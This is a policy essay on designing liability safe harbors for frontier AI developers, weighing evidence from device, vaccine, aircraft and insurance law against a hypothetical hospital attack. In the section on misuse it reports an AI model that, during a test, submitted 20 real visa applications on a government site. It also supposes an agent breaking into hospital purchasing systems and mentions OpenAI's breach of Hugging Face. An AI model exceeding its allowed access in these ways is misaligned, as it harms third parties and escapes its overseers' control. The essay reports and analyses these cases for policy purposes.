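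Little of the aircraft evidence applies to bystanders. The hospitals could keep better backups, but they already have strong reasons to, and they can't control how anyone uses the model. The evidence is more useful for judging the RISE Act, which would protect an AI product's developer but leave doctors liable for relying on the product's mistakes. A doctor who can't pass the blame to the developer has more reason to check the product's answers, much as a pilot who can't sue has more reason to have the plane inspected.

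### What lawsuits do to manufacturers

Medical devices provide better evidence about manufacturers. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a mass lawsuit, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in the category at issue. Competitors' applications in that category also fell, by about half as much. But the slowdown did not extend to the sued companies' other products or their patenting, and applications recovered soon after the litigation ended.

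The new devices also appeared safer. Among reports of problems with devices introduced during or after a lawsuit, a smaller share involved death or injury. Companies also filed more safety-related patents during the suits. Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device, so they could not calculate how often devices hurt people. Still, this is the most direct evidence here that lawsuits push manufacturers toward safer products, and a shield would weaken that pressure.

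The same research confirms that a shield can reduce lawsuits. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Riegel* protected devices with premarket approval, suits over them fell compared with suits over risky devices that had only 510(k) clearance. The drop measures how much the ruling helped manufacturers, but it doesn't show whether they became less careful.

Galasso and Luo also found that lawsuits depend on public information. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let manufacturers send 5.8 million reports of device problems to an unpublished database. Companies with more public reports were more likely to be sued, but additional hidden reports made no difference. The effect is probably stronger for bystanders, since the hospitals may not even know that their attacker used AI. If developers' incident reports stay secret, the threat of a suit may be weak even without a shield.

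### When suppliers walk away

Liability can also stop companies from supplying a useful product. In 1990 Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its product. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. Patients with faulty breast implants sued silicone suppliers for similar reasons. Large suppliers began refusing to sell materials to any implant maker, including those that made heart valves and pacemakers.

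*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) measured the damage by comparing implant patents with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. It left out jaw and breast implants so that the results would not simply reflect the failure of those products. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This difference makes it less likely that the fall happened simply because patients lost interest in implants.

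In 1998 Congress protected suppliers that had no role in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo present this recovery as an illustration rather than a precise estimate of the law's effect. They also cite two earlier studies, one of them their own, that linked higher liability to more research or patenting, so the implant case is not typical.

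They name AI as a field where the same thing could happen, because large suppliers sell a general-purpose input to many start-ups that could go bankrupt after a serious accident. For example, a frontier developer might refuse to sell to a start-up that makes hospital software if the sales were too small to justify the legal risk. The same reasoning applies to claims by bystanders, because a supplier worries about the size of a possible judgment, whoever wins it.

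However, the 1998 exemption is a poor model for the hospital case. DuPont sold a plastic and did not design the implant, whereas the AI developer designed the safeguard and then weakened it with its own update. An exemption like DuPont's would make more sense for a company that supplies the developer with chips. Galasso and Luo also measured inventions, not injuries, and they caution that fewer new devices might mean fewer product failures. They estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting any such benefit.

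### Vaccine trials after the 1986 law

The federal vaccine program protected manufacturers from lawsuits while their products were still in demand, so it might show whether a shield encourages companies to develop better products. Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* counts new clinical trials from 1983 to 1999 for vaccines against diseases affected by three federal policies: the 1986 vaccine law, a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, and a 1993 decision that Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, would cover flu shots. It compares these vaccines with vaccines against 26 diseases that the policies did not affect.

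The policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in new trials, or about 1.2 extra trials a year for each affected disease. More vaccines also reached the market, starting about seven years after each policy. But Finkelstein found no clear increase in patents or animal testing, so companies may have responded mainly by putting existing ideas into trials.

The 2.5-fold figure is weak evidence for liability shields because it combines the effects of the 1986 law and two policies that increased demand. Among the vaccines covered by the 1986 law, trials increased substantially for whooping cough vaccines and for diphtheria and tetanus vaccines, but not for those against polio or against measles, mumps and rubella.

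More trials also do not necessarily mean safer products. Some of the new vaccines may have caused fewer side effects, but the Department of Homeland Security conceded that its own shield might bring less effective technology to market. Finkelstein's results are least useful for predicting harm to bystanders, because the people at risk from a vaccine's side effects also get its protection from disease. An improved vaccine can therefore make up for some of what they lose when Congress limits their right to sue. A new AI model might make an attacker more capable without benefiting the hospitals at all.

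### Whether insurers would reward careful developers

If courts held AI developers liable, many would buy insurance, and the effect on safety would depend partly on how insurers set prices. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, expect insurers to do little to encourage care, because they did little when companies began buying insurance against cyberattacks.

In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. The hope was that insurers would learn which precautions worked and give discounts to companies that took them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers. The market grew, but most insurers set their prices by a company's revenue and industry instead of its security. Schwarcz and Wolff give several reasons:

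- Companies kept many attacks secret, so insurers had little data.
- Attackers changed their methods, which made old data a poor guide. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise.
- Insurers relied on questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if it did so badly.
- One flaw in widely used software could hit thousands of customers at once, so insurers limited how much coverage they sold.

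All four problems apply to AI, and assessing a frontier model is probably harder than assessing a company's network. Insurance can even discourage learning from failures. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff describe how lawyers supplied by cyber insurers sometimes avoided recording which safeguards had failed, because victims could use the record in court. They accept that insurers may handle some AI risks well, such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to produce good data. For most other risks, they would rely on mandatory reporting, audits and tests.

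In the worked example, an insured firm's incentive to be careful depends on how the insurance is priced. Suppose an insurer can't tell how careful a firm is, so it charges every firm $50 million for full coverage, which is the expected harm when a firm takes no care. An insured firm that took high care would spend another $20 million and save nothing. If the insurer could verify high care and cut the price to $5 million, the careful firm would pay $25 million in total instead of $50 million, which is a good reason to be careful.

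Trout (2026) gives the best reply in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in the answer. He argues that even crude prices discourage recklessness, because premiums rise as a company deploys its product more widely. That is true, but such prices would slow a careful developer as much as a careless one. His evidence that insurers can learn is more persuasive. Cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on annual questionnaires, and they have agreed on some basic precautions, such as requiring more than a password to log in.

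Trout's best example is nuclear power, where insurers had very little data about accidents but a lot of money at stake. By the 1970s, they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. The estimate in a government report was once in 20,000 years. Trout says the insurers were roughly right and credits them with helping to make plants safer through inspections and ratings. But federal regulators were inspecting the same plants, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement was due to insurers. An AI insurer would also have to assess a product that changes much faster than a reactor.

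The two sides disagree more about what insurers can achieve than about policy. Trout also wants developers to disclose more, and he thinks clearer liability would lead insurers to spend less on legal defense and more on preventing harm. He suggests that AI companies form a mutual insurer, which its customers own, so that each company has a reason to watch the others.

For now, many insurers are avoiding AI risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Trout writes that OpenAI and Anthropic can't buy as much coverage as they need. This weakens Schwarcz and Wolff's argument for the largest developers. A developer that has to pay a judgment out of its own money has a reason to be careful even if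 no insurer rewards that care. For a small developer, the lack of insurance makes the problem of limited assets worse.

The cyber insurance record is more relevant to bystanders than the aircraft or vaccine studies are, because the insured companies often held other people's data, and those people suffered when a breach exposed it. But the record supports adding regulation, not removing liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California policy group that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause unless the law makes them liable for it. A developer with immunity would have little reason to buy liability insurance, so even an insurer that could price AI risk accurately would have no premium to raise when the developer skipped its April test.

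## What design would suit a safe harbor for frontier models?

A legislature designing a safe harbor for frontier developers has seven choices to make. An existing liability shield is relevant to each, and most of these examples support narrow protection that a careless developer can lose.

| Choice | Closest existing shield | Option it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Online copyright, which protects hosts only from what users upload | Misuse by others, of the kinds the evaluator tested |
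| Form of protection | Nuclear plants, whose owners owe a capped sum | A damages cap or a limited presumption |
| Facts to verify | Medical devices, where protection depends on what the FDA decided | Specific findings in a written record |
| Length of protection | The SAFETY Act's provisional tier | Six months, for a named version |
| Reporting | Small aircraft, whose makers lose protection if they withhold required information | Listed incidents, within 72 hours |
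| End of protection | The SAFETY Act, whose lenient rule on modified products is a warning | An untested update, from the day it ships |
| Payment of victims | Nuclear plants | Required insurance, then a shared pool |

### Misuse and the developer's own systems

Ball would protect a developer when other people misuse its model, but not when the developer's own use causes harm. A recent incident at Anthropic shows why that distinction makes sense. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form during a test. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

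If the model had damaged the department's computers, there would have been no criminal to blame. Anthropic chose the test, ran the model and could have cut off its internet access. The SAFETY Act and the copyright safe harbor mainly protect companies from the consequences of someone else's wrongdoing, so they offer no precedent for a shield here.

AI agents make the line harder to draw. Suppose a drug wholesaler asks an agent to find out what hospitals pay for a medicine, and the agent breaks into their purchasing systems. The wholesaler didn't ask for a crime, and the developer wasn't using the agent for its own purposes. Eastland quotes a researcher who says it is unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

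Current proposals would answer this question differently. A federal policy framework summarized by The Fulcrum would free developers from responsibility for misuse by third parties. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US House, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party had substantially altered the model. The hospitals' attacker did not alter the model, so under that bill the developer could be liable for misuse too.

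The best test for a safe harbor is whether the user was trying to cause the harm. The developer should have to prove that the user was, since it usually holds the logs. The shield would then cover the attack on the hospitals, if the developer met the other conditions, but not the wholesaler's agent.

An attacker could split an attack into innocent-looking requests, leaving no evidence of bad intent in the logs, and an honest developer could then lose its protection. But the developer could use other evidence, such as what the police found on the attacker's computer. If it still couldn't prove misuse, ordinary law would apply, and the hospitals would still have to prove negligence.

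Ball also worries that victims will sue whichever company has the most money. His example is Manus, an agent sold by a Chinese start-up and built partly on Anthropic's models. If a business deployed Manus and hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however little it had contributed. That is a real problem, but a legislature can solve it by making each company pay only for its own share of the fault. The SAFETY Act already does this for pain and suffering. However, victims lose the start-up's share if the start-up has no money.

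### Catastrophic harm

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 and a second model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), set similar thresholds for harm but apply opposite rules above them. The Illinois bill would grant immunity starting at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The Future of Life Institute's bill would impose strict liability at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Ball's variant would protect developers from smaller claims and weaken or remove that protection above a threshold such as $500 million.

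The table compares these rules with a simple $500 million cap. It assumes that all the loss is property damage of a kind the rule covers, and that the developer can pay and was negligent but not grossly negligent or reckless.

| Rule | Victims lose $400 million | Victims lose $600 million | Victims lose $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's variant, with no protection above $500 million | Nothing | $600 million | $1 billion |
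| Illinois bill | $400 million | $600 million | Nothing |
| Strict liability for catastrophes | $400 million | $600 million | $1 billion, without proving negligence |
| $500 million cap | $400 million | $500 million | $500 million |

Any threshold for immunity creates a cliff. Under Ball's variant, victims who lost $499 million would get nothing and victims who lost $501 million could recover everything, so the parties would fight over a few million dollars of damage to decide who paid for all of it. Ball concedes that somebody would have to estimate damages before the lawsuit. A cap avoids this cliff, and the court needs to calculate damages only at the end.

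The Future of Life Institute argues that frontier development resembles blasting or storing explosives, which are dangerous even when done carefully, and that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's labs. Under its rule, the hospitals would not need to show that skipping the April test was careless. Even if their lost revenue didn't count as property damage, the attack would probably count as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

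Supporters of a safe harbor that covers catastrophes can answer that a developer can't lose more than it owns, so most of a trillion-dollar judgment would not make it more careful or compensate the victims. The institute's bill would make every frontier developer in a model's chain of development liable for the whole loss, but that would help only if several companies were involved.

That answer doesn't justify the Illinois bill's immunity, which starts at $1 billion, because the largest developers could probably pay that much. A legislature that accepts the argument should instead cap liability near what a developer could pay.

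Open models are the hardest case for strict liability. The institute would hold developers that release a model's weights liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model, including altered versions. Ball fears that even a negligence rule would become strict liability for these models, because a developer could always have been safer by keeping the weights private. Five years is also long enough in this industry that an attacker might use the old model when better ones were available free, in which case the original release would have made little difference to the danger.

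OpenAI's positions on safe harbors are hard to reconcile. It backed the Illinois bill, a move PPC Land describes as a shift from resisting restrictive bills to supporting one that critics call unusually permissive. But its June 2026 blueprint for federal law opposes "blanket safe harbors from responsibility" for severe harms. OpenAI could answer that the Illinois shield isn't blanket, because a developer must publish two documents to get it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, criticizes the blueprint for leaving open who could sue, what standard of care would apply, and whether obeying the federal rules would block a claim or only count as evidence of care.

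### Would developers accept a smaller reward?

Ball expects some developers to stay out if certification brings only a rebuttable presumption. Whether he is right depends on how much liability the presumption removes. If verification costs $10 million a year and a developer would otherwise expect to pay $40 million a year in damages, it will join only if the presumption cuts those damages by more than a quarter.

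Ohio's presumption would probably pass that test because victims could overturn it on only six grounds. A bare presumption of reasonable care probably wouldn't, since victims already have to prove carelessness. Even full immunity would attract few developers if courts narrowed the underlying liability, as the Supreme Court did for internet providers in *Cox*.

The SAFETY Act shows that companies will apply even for a damages cap, which protects them less than immunity would. But applying to DHS is cheap, and a frontier evaluation would cost far more.

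Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) gives the main argument for a generous reward, which is that a company with immunity can be fully open about its practices without risking liability. But immunity also protects a company that has disclosed very little, as it would under the Illinois bill. A legislature can reward openness without taking anything from victims by reducing the government's own penalties for developers that report problems.

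Large developers may not need liability protection in exchange for agreeing to audits. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's parent company and Meta signed a nonbinding accord with the White House that endorsed independent audits, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House then gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The companies may have signed to avoid stricter rules, and they can walk away from the accord. Still, they accepted audits in principle without getting immunity from victims' suits.

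### What to verify, and how often

The medical device cases support protection only for dangers that a reviewer examined and judged. The certificate for a frontier model should therefore state which version the evaluator tested, which attacks the evaluator tried and how the safeguards performed, rather than declare the model safe.

A developer could fairly object that it would be paying for a certificate that covers very little, though the certificate can become broader as the tests improve. Developers might also choose easy tests, so the regulator should set a minimum and select the evaluator. Khan points out that there are few qualified private auditors. With only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the evaluations themselves, which might be quicker than building a private auditing industry.

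Protecting one version at a time creates a practical problem because, as Ball notes, developers update their models almost weekly. He uses this to argue for certifying the company instead. A full $2 million evaluation every week would cost $104 million a year. A legislature could avoid most of that cost by requiring a short, automated set of safeguard tests before each update and a full review every six months, the interval in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Between full reviews, the developer would repeat the relevant parts only when an update affected a safeguard or added a dangerous ability. The SAFETY Act's provisional tier can last 36 months, which is too long for a product that changes this fast.

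Lawmakers must also decide what happens if the evaluator is late. OpenAI's blueprint would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, to evaluate the most capable models before release, but would let developers release them anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan objects that this rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. The problem is easier to solve in a voluntary safe harbor, because the developer could release the model on schedule but would get no liability shield until the evaluator had finished.

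### Reporting and the end of protection

Existing reporting rules leave too much to the developer. Fischer and Presta (*AI Goes Off Script*, 2026) observe that companies decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified European authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

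A vague reporting trigger is likely to fail. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and Khan notes that four years later the government still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident. A safe harbor could instead list events that take little judgment to identify. For example, it could require a developer to tell its evaluator and the regulator within 72 hours if a model entered someone else's computer system without permission, or if a safeguard the evaluator had tested no longer worked.

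Developers will fear that each report gives victims evidence for a lawsuit. The law could bar victims from presenting the report as an admission of fault but still let them obtain the logs and messages behind it. The government can also reduce its own penalties. In October a White House task force threatened developers with unspecified consequences for late disclosure. Emergent reports that in November the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage companies to report critical incidents. A developer that hid an incident should lose its shield from the day the report was due, much as an aircraft maker loses its protection if it withholds information from the FAA.

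An untested update should end protection from the day it ships, which in the hospital case is April 10. A developer that discovers a serious hole should close it without waiting for a test, but this rule could discourage such urgent repairs. The law could let the developer ship an emergency repair at once and keep its protection if it completes the tests within a week. That exception should cover only changes meant to strengthen a safeguard, or developers would use it for ordinary updates.

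### Who pays the victims

A nuclear plant's owner gets a liability cap but must carry $500 million of insurance, and after a severe accident it gives up the defense that it was careful. A similar trade for AI would let the hospitals collect the first $500 million by proving only that they suffered the losses they claim and that the developer's model contributed to them.

This could help them more than the figure suggests. Ball cites estimates that about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85% in the vaccine program. If lawyers and other costs took half of a $1 billion judgment, the hospitals would keep $500 million after years of litigation. Large corporate plaintiffs probably lose a smaller share, but they would still have to wait.

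Many insurers are excluding AI risks. A developer that can't buy enough coverage could instead deposit its own money or join a mutual insurer with other developers. One that can do neither should not get a liability cap, because its victims would lose part of their claim with no assurance that the rest would be paid. The legislature should also set the amount of the cap, so that it doesn't shrink when insurers offer less coverage, as the SAFETY Act's cap can.

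### Three designs in the hospital case

The same facts lead to very different results under three complete designs:

- **Full immunity.** A private certifier audits the company once a year. Certification blocks every claim over misuse unless the developer was at least grossly negligent.
- **Limited presumption.** The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, but only for the version and the risks that the evaluator tested. Victims can overturn the presumption only with strong evidence.
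- **Insured cap.** The developer owes at most $500 million for an attack using a tested version and must insure that sum. The insurer pays without proof of negligence. Protection lasts six months and depends on prompt incident reports. If the developer ships an untested update, the insurance still pays the first $500 million, but victims who prove negligence can recover the rest from the developer, and the insurer can reclaim its payment.

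In April the developer could test the update and fix any flaw for $8 million on average. Skipping the test creates a 1% chance of the $1 billion attack, or $10 million in expected losses. The developer's share of that $10 million depends on the design and on the hospitals' chance of proving negligence. The last row shows a law that requires the test, offers no shield, and fines violators $1 million a day, the maximum in the July FRONTIER Act. The fines from April 10 to June 10 would total $61 million.

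| Design | What the hospitals recover after the untested update | When testing is cheaper for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Nothing | Never |
| Limited presumption | $1 billion if they prove negligence | If the hospitals' chance of winning is above 80% |
| Insured cap | $500 million, plus $500 million if they prove negligence | If their chance of winning is above 60% |
| Mandatory review, no shield | $1 billion if they prove negligence | Even if they can't win, provided the chance of a full fine is above about 13% |

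Under full immunity, the developer skips the test and the hospitals bear the whole loss. The certifier might have demanded a test after every update, but then the developer would test to keep its certificate rather than because of the harm it could cause.

The limited presumption does not cover the April version, so the hospitals sue under ordinary negligence law. Skipping the test saves the developer $8 million and losing the suit would cost it $10 million, so the hospitals' chance of winning must exceed 80 percent for this suit alone to make testing worthwhile. In practice, the developer would also lose the presumption against other claims about the April version, which gives it a further reason to test.

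The insured cap creates a stronger incentive because the developer is certain to bear the first $500 million if an attack follows. This works only if the insurer can reclaim its payment from the developer. If it couldn't, and charged the same premium whether or not the developer tested, the developer would skip the test because skipping would cost it at most $5 million on average.

The designs also differ if the developer repeats the tests honestly and they miss the weakness. The hospitals then get nothing under full immunity, probably nothing under the limited presumption, and $500 million under the insured cap. With no shield, they could sue but would struggle to show that the developer was careless. A developer that expects to prove its care in court may refuse the insured cap, because it would be agreeing to pay for accidents that were not its fault. Congress may therefore have to make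 this design compulsory, as it did for nuclear plants.

None of the three voluntary designs would persuade a developer with $300 million to run the test. It can't lose more than it has, so skipping the test would cost it at most $3 million on average. But the insured cap would give the hospitals $500 million from the insurer, and perhaps the developer's own $300 million if the law let victims collect from the developer before the insurer did. The mandatory law would make testing cheaper than skipping for this developer if the chance of a full fine was above about 8%, assuming the hospitals were sure to win.

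### The case for mandatory review without immunity

A mandatory review covers developers that would never volunteer for one, including those that don't expect anyone to sue them successfully. The hospitals can still sue if the evaluator misses a flaw, and the prospect of paying damages gives the developer a reason to look for problems the evaluator didn't consider.

Imperfect evaluations do less damage under this approach because passing one doesn't bring immunity. A mistaken pass is a missed opportunity to prevent harm, but the victims can still sue. Congress could therefore begin requiring evaluations now, years before they are good enough to replace a trial.

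A regulator with the power to block a release can also act before anybody is hurt. This matters most for catastrophes, which damages can't undo. Hashim and colleagues describe three federal bills, as they stood in early December, that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. A revised FRONTIER Act, which relies on private verifiers, would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft from September would override them, but that it also includes a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models.

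Even leading developers have proposed mandatory testing. OpenAI's blueprint would require it without letting the evaluator block a release. Khan reports that in June Anthropic proposed a system like aircraft certification, in which the government could stop or reverse a deployment that failed. If developers will accept compulsory tests, the public has little reason to give up its right to sue in exchange for voluntary ones.

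The best argument against mandatory review is that the government may do it badly. CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for scarce experts, and Khan estimates that an early House draft implied a budget of about $100 million a year. An understaffed regulator could delay useful models for months or approve them without looking closely. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. A voluntary program could start smaller and let several private evaluators try different methods, which is one of Ball's main reasons for preferring it.

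But a shield would need the same scarce evaluators and would rely on them more heavily. The more useful lesson from these problems is that Congress should not restrict lawsuits until the review that replaces them works. Khan similarly warns that if Congress overrides state laws before CAISI's methods exist, the country could have neither state rules nor a working federal system.

Mandatory review alone also does nothing for people already harmed. Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* points out that Illinois's audit law, SB 315, gives injured individuals no right to sue. The hospitals would depend on ordinary tort law, which might not compensate them for lost revenue. Lawmakers could fix that by adding the insurance requirement from the insured cap, or a clearer right to sue like the one Wu describes in Trahan's CLAIM Act.

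The single disastrous court ruling that Ball fears would still be possible. A legislature could make it less likely by telling courts to treat a good evaluation as evidence that the developer took care. The jury could then hear from the developer about the tests it ran and from the hospitals about the tests it skipped.

### Matching the design to the circumstances

The right choice depends mainly on how well evaluators can find dangers and whether developers can pay for the harm they might cause.

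| | Developer can pay for the harm | Developer can't pay for the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations miss many dangers | Mandatory review with full liability | Mandatory review with full liability and required insurance |
| Evaluations find most dangers | Limited presumption | Insured cap, with a shared pool for larger losses |

The table leaves out full immunity because it would also require three other conditions: the evaluator checks every important update, a fund pays the victims, and courts decide cases so badly that developers behave better without them. Immunity can make a poor developer more careful, but a mandatory test can do the same while leaving victims free to sue.

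A developer worth $20 billion can pay for the attack on the hospitals but not for a trillion-dollar catastrophe, so a legislature could leave it fully liable for the first and require it to join an insurance pool for the second. Evaluations also vary in quality. A safeguard's measured resistance to a fixed set of attacks might justify a limited presumption in the developer's favor for the risk it addresses, but a developer should get no protection yet for passing a misalignment test.
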